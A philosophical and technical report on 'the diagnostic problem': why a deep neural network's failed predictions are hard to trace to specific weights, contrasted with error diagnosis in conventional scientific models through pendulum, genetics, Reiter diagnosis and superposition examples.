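# Correcting Errors in Opaque Neural Networks: The Diagnostic Problem

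## Models, parameters and representation

Scientists use models to predict and explain parts of the world, and they learn a good deal from a model's errors. With a conventional model, they can often trace a wrong prediction to one assumption or number, revise it and test again. Deep neural networks, which underlie most of today's artificial intelligence and a growing share of scientific prediction, are hard to correct this way. A network contains thousands to billions of numbers that a computer has fitted to data, and generally nobody can say what any one of them stands for, so when the network fails, there is no particular number to suspect. This difficulty has no settled name, so this report calls it "the diagnostic problem".

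### A coefficient and a weight

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher who wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills among school students. Her data come from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. She begins with a straight line that predicts a student's mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese:

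$$\hat{y} = 10.46 + 0.77\,x$$

Here $x$ is the student's Portuguese grade minus the average, which is 12.55. The line predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with an average Portuguese grade, and 0.77 points more for each additional point in Portuguese. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 runs from 0.63 to 0.91, so she can conclude that the two grades are strongly and positively related, as long as the assumptions behind the fit hold (for instance, that the relation is a straight line).

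She then fits a three-layer neural network to all the student attributes in the data, including age and parents' education. On held-out students, the mean squared error drops from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error shrinks from about four grade points to about three. Part of this gain may come from the extra attributes, since the line used only one. But no number in the network corresponds to the 0.77. A high value of one first-layer weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network.

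The *target* of a model is the part of the world that the model is about, here the students' grades and whatever connects them. A *parameter* is a number in the model that someone sets by measurement, by theory or by fitting to data. The 0.77 and every weight in the network are parameters, but only the 0.77 is a *representational parameter*, meaning that it stands for an identifiable quantity or relation in the target. It represents only an association, so it does not establish whether better language teaching would raise mathematics grades.

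### What a network computes

The researcher's network is a *feed-forward* network, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. One formula describes all of it:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma_3\big(W_3\,\sigma_2(W_2\,\sigma_1(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3\big)$$

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. The input $x$ is now the full list of a student's attributes, and $W_1$ is a table of weights. Each *unit* in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the attributes, adds a constant from $b_1$ and applies a fixed *activation function*, $\sigma_1$. This network uses a common one that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The results, called *activations*, are the inputs to the second layer, and the last layer outputs the predicted grade. Without the activation functions, the three layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

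Training adjusts only the weights $W$ and the constants $b$. A *loss function* measures how far each prediction is from the true value, here by the squared difference. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training data. People choose the number of layers and the activation functions beforehand, mostly by rules of thumb and by what has predicted well. The loss depends on the weights only through the final prediction, so training does not favor weights that correspond to anything in a student's life.

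The formula also shows why a single weight has no fixed effect. For example, $W_1^{(3,2)}$ connects the second attribute to the third unit of the first layer. If that unit's sum is well below zero for a given student, its activation is zero and a small change to the weight has no effect. If the sum is positive, the change passes to the second layer, where it is multiplied by other weights, some positive and some negative, and reaches units that may or may not be at zero. The same increase can therefore raise one student's predicted grade and lower another's.

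### Two senses of "representation"

AI researchers often call a network's activations "representations", which can suggest that parts of the network stand for parts of the world after all. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) traces much of the confusion to two meanings of the word. In the *relational* sense, used by philosophers of science, a part of a model represents a part of the target by standing for it, as the 0.77 does. In the *functional* sense, common in neuroscience and AI, an internal state is a representation if it does a job in the system, such as helping to produce an accurate output.

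Duede argues that patterns in a network's activations are evidence about how it processes its inputs, and that it takes a further argument to show that its layers represent facts about the world. His example is a network that Jha and colleagues trained to predict the formation enthalpy of materials (the heat that a compound absorbs or gives off when it forms from its elements). They observed that activations in the first layer grouped the chemical elements by their place in the periodic table, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they had assumed from the start that the layers represent chemical facts. The input and output layers don't need this further argument, because people assign their meaning directly, for example by using one number for an age and another for a grade.

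Models differ in how many of their parts have such meanings. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model *elementwise representational* if all its variables, relations and parameters each represent something in the phenomenon. Modelers achieve this by choosing a few variables carefully, allowing only a narrow class of relations between them, and either interpreting or removing any element that has no meaning. This helps when the model needs changing. If the straight line predicts poorly for some students, the researcher can add a term for parents' education, keep the rest of the model and check whether the errors shrink. The coefficient on the Portuguese grade will probably change, but she can interpret the new value as the association among students whose parents have the same education.

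The alternative is *holistic representation*, in which the model represents its target only as a whole, through its input-output behaviour. For a squared loss, the best possible predictor is the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, which here is the average mathematics grade among students with given attributes. A well-trained network approximates this function, so the network as a whole represents something definite even if no individual weight does. Freiesleben and colleagues use this fact to design "property descriptors", methods that extract answers about the target from the network's overall behaviour.

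Duede treats the difference as one of degree and illustrates it with two conventional models. Linear regression lies near the fine-grained end, since nearly everything in the equation can be interpreted in terms of the target. Lattice gas automata lie towards the other end. Physicists have used them because simulating a fluid this way takes less computation than solving the equations of fluid flow. These models advance in discrete time steps on a two-dimensional grid. They reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but the grid does not accurately describe what water consists of. Less can therefore be learned from an error in the simulated flow, since nobody believed that the rules of the grid were true of water in the first place.

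Duede places deep networks among these highly idealized models, with the reservation that they tend to fail on data unlike their training data. This seems to set them apart from "minimal models" such as the lattice gas, whose strength is capturing what a broad class of systems has in common.

### Opacity

Someone could print out every weight of the grade network and still not know why it predicts 14 for one student and 9 for another. Philosophers call this *opacity*. The standard definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time, which are roughly those that matter for justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. Humphreys was writing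 about computer simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any human to retrace.

This needs a slight extension for networks, because all of their numbers are available. Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a network is fully transparent in the mathematical sense, since every weight is open to inspection, but people lack an intelligible interpretation of the mathematics in terms of the target. Opacity is therefore the condition in which people cannot know or grasp the facts that explain a system's outputs, even if they can inspect every number in it.

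Opacity also comes at different levels, and errors can hide at each of them. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computation:

- **The algorithm:** the high-level rules that take inputs to outputs.
- **The structure:** how the code carries out those rules. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, once implemented the same model in two standard software packages. When they compared the results they found coding errors of which their field had been unaware.
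- **The run:** what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements, and no amount of reading the code would reveal it.

Knowledge of a network at one level does not guarantee knowledge at another. Creel notes that in a small network one can trace every unit's response to an image and so predict how the network will classify it. The trace does not show why the classification succeeds or how much each unit contributed. The observer does not know the algorithm, because nobody wrote one down and training produced whatever rules the network follows. Duede is more pessimistic and holds that deep networks are also opaque in their structure.

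### The argument in four steps

These distinctions make it possible to state precisely why a network's errors might be uninformative. Below, a "claim" is something a model's user accepts about the target by accepting part of the model. For example, the user of the straight line accepts that the two grades rise together.

1. To learn about the target from a model's error, one must find out which of the claims built into the model is false.
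2. This requires a model whose parts each correspond to an identifiable claim.
3. The weights of a trained network correspond to no such claims.
4. So a network's errors cannot teach us about the target in this way.

The conclusion closes one route and leaves others open, and each premise has its critics.

People often learn from opaque models, which one might raise as an objection to the first premise, but opacity is a greater obstacle when a model fails. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%, and this convinced them that a relation existed. They then formulated a conjecture whose justification did not depend on the network. The mathematicians did learn from an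 opaque model, but they learned from its success. Had the accuracy stayed at 25%, they could not have told whether the link was absent, the network was too small or the training was poor.

The second premise assumes that the claims must attach to small parts. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares networks to toy models such as Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. No real city works like the checkerboard, where moving is free and people care only about who their neighbours are, but the model still supports the inference that even weak preferences make a city prone to segregation. Sullivan argues that a network can likewise represent its target even if its low-level internals represent nothing, as long as people can map high-level facts about the network, such as which features contributed most to a decision, onto claims about the target. If so, a false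 claim could be found at that higher level. Sullivan grants that the right mapping may be unknown in a given case, and one would need it to trace a failed prediction to a false claim.

The third premise has the most support, though philosophers still dispute whether networks represent their targets. Duede argues only that there is no good reason to think individual units or weights carry specifiable meanings, which does not prove that they carry none. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) makes a stronger claim about generic networks, which are built without theoretical knowledge of their subject. Kieval argues that nothing in the way people build these networks connects a parameter value to a feature of the target. On Kieval's account, size is not the main obstacle, since each coefficient in a linear model has its own meaning even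 when there are far too many for anyone to take in. In a network, even a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer encodes more features of its input than it has units.

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) compares the sources of error in traditional scientific models and in machine learning, including badly determined parameters. It finds that machine learning models differ mainly in degree, being more flexible and having many more parameters. That seems right about where errors come from, but it does not settle whether anyone can find them. A scientist can check a badly determined regression coefficient against other evidence because it is a false statement about the target, whereas a badly determined weight is only a poor contribution to a sum, with no independent measurement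 to compare it with.

### Three aims of error correction

The argument concerns learning about the target, but people who correct an error may also want to repair the model's behaviour or predict where else it will fail. Suppose the grade network keeps underestimating students from one school. Retraining it with more data from that school may remove the error without anyone finding out what caused it. An analyst might instead discover that the network does badly wherever a school contributed few students, and so predict failures at other schools without knowing the cause. To learn something about the target, she would have to establish what is different about the school. It may grade mathematics more leniently, for example, or language skills may matter less there.

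Freiesleben and colleagues draw a related distinction between auditing a model and using it for scientific inference. An auditor is sceptical and checks the model against known facts or standards, while a scientist drawing inferences trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. That trust is reasonable only after several rounds of auditing and improvement. Repairing a model and predicting its failures fit the auditor's stance well. Learning about the target from an error is more awkward, because the error is a reason to withdraw the trust that the inference needs. A researcher using the straight line can stop trusting one assumption and still trust the others, but she has no obvious way to divide her trust in a network that represents its target only as a whole.

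## How scientists trace a failed prediction to its cause

When a conventional model fails, scientists usually keep most of it. They notice a discrepancy, list what could have caused it, run further tests to distinguish between the possible causes, revise one of them and make a new prediction. A pendulum example illustrates these five steps and how much they depend on knowledge that the failed prediction does not provide.

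### A slow pendulum

The period $T$ of a pendulum is the time it takes to swing out and back. For small swings, it depends on the pendulum's length $L$ and on the acceleration due to gravity, $g$:

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

A student hangs a metal ball from a thread, measures the length as 0.25 m and takes $g$ to be 9.81 m/s². The pendulum formula predicts that twenty swings will take 20.06 seconds. Her stopwatch shows 20.85 seconds, which is 3.9% longer, and she gets the same result when she repeats the experiment.

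Next she needs a list of possible causes. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* sorts the errors of scientific models into four sources: the measurements, the model itself, the approximations used to get predictions from it, and the fitting of its free parameters. Here the ruler or the stopwatch may be inaccurate. The formula is an approximation that gets worse for wide swings, which take longer than narrow ones. The value of $g$ may also be wrong. Any of these could produce an excess of 3.9%, so she cannot tell from the first experiment which one is responsible.

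She therefore lengthens the thread until she reads 1 m and times another twenty swings. For each possible cause, the table shows how much the observed time would exceed the prediction if that cause alone explained the result at 0.25 m.

| Suspect | Excess at 0.25 m | Excess at 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Length reading 0.02 m too short | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| True $g$ is 9.08 m/s² | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Stopwatch runs 3.9% fast | 3.9% | 3.9% |
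| Student stops the watch 0.79 s late | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Ball swings about 45° to each side | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The stopwatch shows 40.52 seconds, 1.0% more than the predicted 40.12, which only an error in the length would explain. An error of 0.02 m is 8% of the shorter length and 2% of the longer one. Because the period grows with the square root of the length, the periods would be off by about 4% and 1%. A wrong $g$ would change every period by the same factor. She checks and finds that she measured to the top of the ball, while $L$ runs to its centre, 2 cm further down.

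She adds 2 cm to her readings and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For a reading of 0.60 m, the revised model predicts 31.59 seconds for twenty swings, where the old one predicted 31.08. She needs to test the revised model at a new length because she used the first two results to choose the correction.

She could also have calculated the correction. If the true length is the reading plus an unknown $\delta$, then $T^2 = 4\pi^2(L+\delta)/g$, and dividing the equation for one length by the equation for the other removes $g$:

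$$\frac{T_2^2}{T_1^2} = \frac{L_2+\delta}{L_1+\delta}$$

Her times have a ratio of 3.78, which gives $\delta = 0.02$ m. Any constant error in the stopwatch's rate cancels, as does $g$, so she can find the error in the length without knowing either.

### Duhem's problem

The student's conclusion holds only for the suspects on her list. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that every failed prediction has such a list, because nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from a hypothesis $H$ together with auxiliary assumptions $A$, such as assumptions about the instruments. If an observation contradicts the prediction, logic establishes only that $H$ and $A$ are not both true. In Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one ought to be changed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of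 Scientific Theory*, W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all claims to knowledge, and philosophers now often refer to the Duhem–Quine thesis.

Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, accept this as a point of logic. They separate it from the "epistemic" form of the problem, in which people know something about the suspects beyond the fact that at least one is false. Every solution they survey depends on such extra knowledge. Duhem's own answer was that scientists have "good sense", which Dietrich and Honenberger find unhelpful because it gives no justified criteria for choosing. The student had a criterion because she knew how each suspect's effect would change with the length.

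Prior confidence is another kind of extra knowledge. Suppose the student is initially 99% sure of her value for $g$ and 90% sure of her value for the length, and nothing else could be wrong. If the two are independent, and an error in either or both would be equally likely to produce the discrepancy, Bayes' theorem lowers her confidence in $g$ to about 91% and her confidence in the length to about 8%. Jon Dorling used this kind of calculation in 1979 to show that a failed prediction can greatly reduce confidence in an auxiliary assumption while barely affecting confidence in the main theory.

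Critics of the Bayesian approach object that its starting probabilities are often arbitrary. The assumption of independence can also fail. If the student had measured $g$ with this same pendulum and ruler, the error in the length would have carried over into $g$.

### Testing suspects separately

The philosopher Deborah Mayo relies on testing each possible cause of the failure rather than on prior confidence. As Dietrich and Honenberger present her view, scientists should first establish that the anomaly is real and then check whether the assumptions of the experiment hold. They should accept a new assumption, or reject an old one, only if that change passes a *severe* test. A test is severe if a false claim would be very unlikely to pass it.

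The result at 0.25 m is not a severe test of the claim that the length is wrong. Some error in the length could explain an excess of any size, so the explanation would have fitted even if the real cause had been a wrong value of $g$. At 1 m, the same explanation predicts an excess of 1.0%, whereas a wrong $g$ predicts 3.9%. Over twenty swings these predictions differ by more than a second, so a careful student with a stopwatch can tell which is right.

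To judge a test's severity, a scientist has to know how often the test goes wrong. In an example from Elliott Sober, a researcher expects a cell to be stained, but it looks unstained under the microscope. She has two microscopes and has lost track of which one she is using, so she tries both on cells whose state she already knows. One makes 6 of 100 stained cells look unstained and the other 14 of 100, while nearly all the unstained cells look unstained through either. Whichever microscope she is using, an unstained appearance is therefore at least seven times as likely if the cell is unstained as if it is stained. She can learn this because she can test the microscopes on known cases, independently of the hypothesis about this cell.

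### What a false model can teach

Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, is more dismissive of Duhem's problem and calls the Duhem–Quine thesis a "mythology" among philosophers. He points out that car mechanics and pathologists trace faults to particular parts every day, and that scientists revise their models piece by piece. He cites Glymour's 1980 work for a general analysis of how they do it. These examples of practice don't refute the logical point, but they support his claim that people can learn from a model's failures if they can attribute its errors to particular parts or assumptions.

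His main case is the first genetic maps. In 1911 Thomas Hunt Morgan proposed that paired chromosomes wind around each other and exchange segments. Genes far apart on a chromosome should then separate more often than genes close together. Two years later, Alfred Sturtevant used the frequency of separation as a measure of distance to map six fruit fly genes. If gene B lies between A and C, the frequency for A and C should equal the frequency for A and B plus the frequency for B and C. This held over short distances, but over long ones the frequency for A and C was smaller than the sum.

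The geneticists could find the reason among the model's own assumptions. Simple addition supposes that at most one exchange happens between two genes. A second exchange puts the outer genes back together, and an observer who tracks only those two counts no exchange at all. J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1919 what would happen if exchanges occurred at random along the chromosome. The observed frequency $R$ depends on the map distance $D$ as follows:

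$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2D}\right)$$

For two neighbouring intervals with $D = 0.25$ each, this gives a frequency of about 0.20 per interval. For the outer pair, the formula gives 0.32, compared with 0.39 from adding the two frequencies.

Sturtevant had noticed another discrepancy in 1913. Double exchanges were rarer than they would be if exchanges occurred independently. He inferred that one exchange prevents another nearby, an effect he called interference. The geneticists learned something about chromosomes from both discrepancies because they knew what the simple model assumed and could work out how the results would look if a given assumption were false.

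Wimsatt expects less from "phenomenological" models, which are built only to describe or predict data, without claiming that their variables exist. A generic neural network seems to belong in this class. He also warns that fitting can hide an error. If the student had adjusted $g$ to make the formula match her result at 0.25 m, she would have got 9.08 m/s² and seen no discrepancy at that length, but her predictions at 1 m would have been 2.9% too long. Wimsatt recommends checking whether the fitted value occurs in nature. $g$ is not that low anywhere on the Earth's surface, so she could have caught the mistake without testing a second length.

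### Assumptions nobody listed

Sometimes nobody has written down the false assumption. Lindley Darden, a philosopher who compares revising theories to medical diagnosis, illustrates this with a breeding experiment that Lucien Cuénot reported in 1905. Yellow coat colour is dominant in mice, so Mendel's theory predicts that two yellow hybrids will have, on average, one pure yellow offspring and one non-yellow for every two hybrids, or three yellow mice to one of another colour. Cuénot counted only 2.55 to one, and he could not breed any pure yellow mice.

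As Dietrich and Honenberger retell the case, the geneticists who tried to explain the failed prediction all suspected the theory's account of how hereditary factors separate and recombine, because the 3:1 ratio was derived from it. They disagreed about what was wrong with that account. Cuénot proposed that germ cells carrying the yellow factor avoid combining with each other. Morgan argued that germ cells are never pure, and that even one that seems pure carries a second, latent factor. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little proposed that pure yellow embryos die.

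The third explanation predicts a ratio of 2:1. Cuénot's figure lies between 2 and 3, so the ratio alone was weak evidence. But if a quarter of the embryos died, litters should also be smaller, and Cuénot's crosses had produced fewer young. Castle and Little had found that the theory's users assumed, without ever saying so, that all offspring are equally likely to survive.

Darden gives scientists strategies for such cases, including deliberately searching for implicit assumptions. Dietrich and Honenberger consider her approach one of the most promising but have two reservations. It may not work for theories whose parts are more densely connected than those of Mendelian genetics, and scientists who follow it look for the error in the theory first, even though the experiment might be at fault.

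A discrepancy between prediction and observation may give scientists little indication of where to look for the error. Uranus, for example, strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet pulling on Uranus. He calculated roughly where the missing planet, Neptune, should be, and observers confirmed its existence in 1846. New World Encyclopedia's *Confirmation holism* uses this case to illustrate the Duhem–Quine thesis.

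Mercury's orbit also differed from Newton's predictions, with its closest point to the Sun shifting about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than expected. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time close to the Sun, and astronomers searched for a planet there without success. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra shift, so the error was in Newton's theory of gravity. Le Verrier's second proposal was reasonable, given how well the first had worked. Evidence from outside the original discrepancy distinguished the two cases, with the sighting of a planet in the first and a new theory that gave the right amount in the second.

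### Diagnosis as a formal procedure

Computer scientists have made this kind of reasoning precise for machines. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts with a list of components, a description of the system and an observation. The description specifies how each component behaves when it works normally. If the observation contradicts the assumption that all the components work normally, at least one of them is faulty.

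A *diagnosis* is a set of components, $\Delta$, that could be the faulty ones. Writing $SD$ for the system description, $OBS$ for the observation and $AB(c)$ for the statement that component $c$ is abnormal, Reiter requires that the following statements be consistent with one another:

$$SD \cup OBS \cup \{AB(c) : c \in \Delta\} \cup \{\neg AB(c) : c \notin \Delta\}$$

He also requires $\Delta$ to be minimal, so that no smaller set contained in it would do. Otherwise one could always declare every component broken.

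To find the diagnoses, one looks for *conflict sets*, which are groups of components that cannot all be sound. Suppose tests show that A and B cannot both be sound, and that B and C cannot both be sound. At least one member of each pair must then be faulty. A fault in B alone would explain both results, and so would faults in A and C together, so the minimal diagnoses are {B} and {A, C}. The set {A, B} also covers both conflicts, but it is not minimal because B alone is enough. Reiter proved that, in general, the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one member of every conflict set.

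One of his examples is a device with three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier receives 3 and 2 and should output 6. The first adder sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second adder sums those of multipliers 2 and 3, so both should output 12. In fact the first outputs 10 and the second 12. There are four diagnoses:

- multiplier 1 alone
- the first adder alone
- multipliers 2 and 3 together
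- multiplier 2 and the second adder together

Multiplier 2 cannot be the only faulty part, because a wrong output from it would also make the second sum wrong unless another fault cancelled the effect. An engineer can narrow the list by measuring inside the device. If multiplier 1 outputs 6, the first adder is the only component that could be responsible on its own, though both double faults remain possible.

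Reiter notes that people usually prefer explanations with a single fault, since they expect components to fail independently. The student did too. Stopping the watch 1.2 seconds late and using a value of $g$ about 4% too low would together have produced both of her results, but a single error in the length was more plausible. Confirming that error required a second look at the ball.

The method requires a complete list, drawn up in advance, of the components that might fail and how each should behave. Reiter acknowledges that his theory therefore cannot handle "bridge faults" in circuits, in which two wires that should be separate make contact. The accidental connection is not on the list of components, just as Neptune was not on the list of planets. For a neural network, the components would be easy to list, since a computer can print every weight. But nobody could specify how a given weight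 should behave, so there is no way to call it abnormal.

### How often tracing works

Conventional models do not always allow this kind of diagnosis either. In the pendulum experiment, changing the length cannot distinguish a wrong $g$ from a stopwatch that runs fast, because both errors multiply every period by a constant. Parameters are *unidentifiable* if the available data cannot determine their separate values. Hydrologists call a related problem *equifinality*, in which river models with very different parameter values match the recorded flow about equally well. For example, more rain with more evaporation can leave the same amount of water in the river as less of both.

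Systems biologists speak of "sloppy" models, whose predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others. In a simple extreme case, a cell makes a protein at a constant rate $s$ and breaks down a fraction $d$ of it per hour. Starting from nothing, the amount after $t$ hours is

$$x(t) = \frac{s}{d}\left(1 - e^{-dt}\right)$$

The amount eventually settles at $s/d$, so doubling both rates leaves the final amount unchanged. A biologist who measures only the final amount can work out the ratio of the rates, but not either rate itself. If the model predicts the wrong final amount, she cannot tell from that measurement which rate is wrong.

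She can still take other measurements, because each rate stands for a process in the cell. She can time how long the protein takes to reach half its final level, which depends on $d$ alone, or block production and time how long half of the protein takes to disappear. Similarly, the student can compare her stopwatch with another clock. A parameter that is unidentifiable in one experiment may be easy to determine in another, as long as people know what it represents.

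In larger models, there may be no second experiment that tests a possible cause separately. A hydrological model may use one number for how easily water moves through the soil of a whole valley, although soil varies from field to field and no instrument measures the combined value. Modelers then fit the number to the river's flow, and the fitted value can compensate for errors elsewhere in the model, much as errors in different parts of a climate model can cancel. The number has a physical meaning, but its fitted value may be a poor estimate of the soil's actual properties. Tracing is routine in circuits and in many laboratory experiments, where people can test the few possible causes separately, but it is closer to an ideal for large models fitted to limited data.

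The case against learning from a network's errors relied on two premises that are too strong: that one must find the false claim behind an error, and that this requires a model whose parts each correspond to a claim. For decades, astronomers could conclude from the Mercury anomaly only that something was wrong with their theory of gravity or their inventory of the solar system. That was still useful to know, and the anomaly later provided a test for Einstein's theory. The geneticists traced the yellow-mouse anomaly to one large part of their theory and worked from there, without needing a meaning for every part. It seems that a model need only have parts, at some scale, whose expected behaviour people know and can check separately from the rest.

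Even then, people learn little from a failure unless they had good reason to expect success. Newton's failure to predict Mercury's orbit was informative because his theory had worked almost everywhere else, and astronomers could explain why it should work there too. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* argues that a machine learning model's failure is less likely to bring valuable insight, because researchers had weaker reasons to believe the model must succeed.

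## Why a network's weights cannot be read one by one

A network's size is one obstacle to tracing an error to one of its weights, but others exist even in a tiny network.

A staircase lamp has a switch at the bottom and another at the top, and it is lit if exactly one of them is up. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. A network with two *hidden* units (units between the input and the output) can predict whether the lamp is lit:

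$$\hat{y} = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

ReLU, the grade network's activation function, turns negative sums into zero. With one switch up, the units output 1 and 0, so the prediction is 1 (lit). With both up, they output 2 and 1, so the prediction is $2 - 2 = 0$ (dark). We call this the counting network because its first unit counts the raised switches.

### Different weights, same function

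Consider a single unit with one input. The formulas $2\,\text{ReLU}(3x)$, $6\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $1\,\text{ReLU}(6x)$ look different, but all three give $6x$ for a positive $x$ and zero for a negative one. In general, one can multiply everything that enters a ReLU unit by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing any prediction. The counting network could therefore also be

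$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2) - 20\,\text{ReLU}(0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2 - 0.1)$$

The order of the hidden units is also arbitrary, as long as each unit keeps its own connections, so a layer of ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Because of these *symmetries*, the value of a weight has no meaning by itself. A weight of 3 does not show that $x$ has a strong effect, because another network with a 1 in that place can make exactly the same predictions.

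The biologist could solve her problem with the protein by taking a second measurement, but no experiment on the staircase could show whether the weight is 2 or 20, because the two versions give the same output for every possible input. Anyone with the file can look up the weight, but the staircase does not determine its value.

Symmetry alone does not prove that individual weights are meaningless, though. The pendulum's length is 0.25 in metres and about 0.82 in feet, but it is still a meaningful quantity. Some combinations of weights also stay the same under rescaling. In the single-unit example, $2 \times 3$, $6 \times 1$ and $1 \times 6$ all equal 6, which is the slope for positive $x$ and as easy to interpret as the 0.77 in the grade formula. A convention could even remove the ambiguity. Many training procedures penalize large weights, and among pairs of positive weights whose product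 is 6, the sum of squares is smallest when both are about 2.45. This selects one of many equivalent networks but adds no information about the target.

In a network with more layers, the combinations that survive become hard to use. Suppose the grade network simply outputs the weighted sum in its last layer. The slope of the predicted grade with respect to attribute $j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{k\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{i\ \text{active}} W_3^{(1,k)}\, W_2^{(k,i)}\, W_1^{(i,j)}$$

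A unit is active here if its sum is positive. With ten units in each hidden layer, the slope is the sum of up to 100 products, and the student's inputs determine which products are included. The total is well defined, but it describes the network's behaviour only for students much like this one, and a single weight contributes to many such totals.

Kieval points out that linear models avoid this problem. Raising one variable while the others stay fixed always moves the prediction in the same direction, and modelers can work out how uncertainty about a coefficient carries over to the prediction. In the counting network, raising the bottom switch turns the lamp on or off depending on the position of the top one. The real lamp behaves the same way, as does a conventional formula for it, $y = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, yet people can interpret every term in that formula. The last term, for instance,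 corrects for the case in which both switches are up. Nonlinearity makes weights harder to interpret, but a nonlinear model can still have meaningful parts.

### Several features in one neuron

Diagnosis also requires changing one suspected cause of an error while keeping the others fixed. Superposition makes this difficult because several features share the same neurons.

Suppose a layer of the grade network has only two neurons but has to keep track of three facts about a student: whether the student has repeated a year ($z_1$), has a long journey to school ($z_2$) or takes private lessons ($z_3$). Each is 1 if true and 0 if not. The layer can represent them as three arrows in a plane, at angles of 120 degrees to one another:

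$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The layer's activations are the sum of the arrows for the features that are true of the student. For simplicity, we assume that the layer has no activation function, so its activations can be negative. The first neuron's activation is $z_1 - 0.5z_2 - 0.5z_3$, and the second's is $0.87z_2 - 0.87z_3$. The first neuron therefore responds to all three features, and the second responds to $z_2$ and $z_3$.

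To read one feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that feature's arrow and adds the results. For the repeated year, this gives 1 if the student has repeated a year and neither other fact is true. If the student only has a long journey, it gives $-0.5$. The next layer can turn that into zero with a ReLU, so a student with just one feature is read correctly. But if a student has repeated a year and has a long journey, both features read as 0.5. If all three facts are true, the arrows cancel and all three features read as zero.

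The benefit of this arrangement depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is independently present in 1% of students. The squared error, summed over the three features, then averages about 0.00015. A layer that used a separate neuron for each of two features and always marked the third as absent would average 0.01, over sixty times as much. If each feature were present in half of the students, however, superposition would have a slightly larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.50. Training that rewards accuracy can therefore favor superposition when features are rare, even though it makes the neurons harder to interpret.

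Suppose the network predicts grades that are too low for students who have repeated a year. An analyst finds that the predicted grade depends on the first neuron with a weight of $-2$, so a repeated year lowers the prediction by two points. She changes the weight to $-1$. The penalty for a repeated year falls to one point, but the bonuses for a long journey and for private lessons also fall, from one point each to half a point. Adjusting the second neuron's weight as well would not fully solve the problem, because the three arrows add up to zero. The three effects must therefore also add up to zero, so she cannot change one without changing at least one other.

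Kieval cites 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues for the observation that neurons in real networks behave like this. In the example, the direction of each arrow has one meaning even though neither neuron does, which suggests looking for meaning in directions instead of single neurons. Methods such as sparse autoencoders try to find such directions in a network's activations.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) links distinct directions in the weight space of large pre-trained models to particular tasks. A direction in weight space is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. For example, one can train a model further on a task, subtract its old weights from the new ones, and add some multiple of the difference to the original model to give it more of that skill. Favero connects this "task arithmetic" to the modular structure of the weights. Here the meaning belongs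 to a pattern across many weights, which corresponds to a skill. This could help someone repair a model, but they can add or remove a skill without finding a false claim about the target.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Good results on a test may not reveal much about what is inside a network. A training problem is *underspecified* if several networks fit the data and pass the test equally well but behave differently elsewhere. The lamp is a small example. Another network predicts it from the difference between the switches:

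$$\hat{y} = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

This difference network is also right for all four combinations of switch positions, so both networks get a perfect score on a test that includes only those positions. But if sensors report the positions and both switches are stuck halfway, so that $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. The two networks therefore compute different functions, and no rescaling could turn one into the other.

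If the lamp is dark, the counting network has made an error. The engineer can't conclude that one of its weights was wrong, because every weight helped produce four correct predictions out of four. The error wouldn't have surprised anyone who knew how the training data were limited. The problem is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the network receives in use.

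The two networks also divide up the problem differently. When the switches are in their normal positions, the second unit of the counting network is active only if both are up, and no unit in the difference network responds this way. Two networks can therefore both predict accurately while their hidden units respond to different facts about the staircase.

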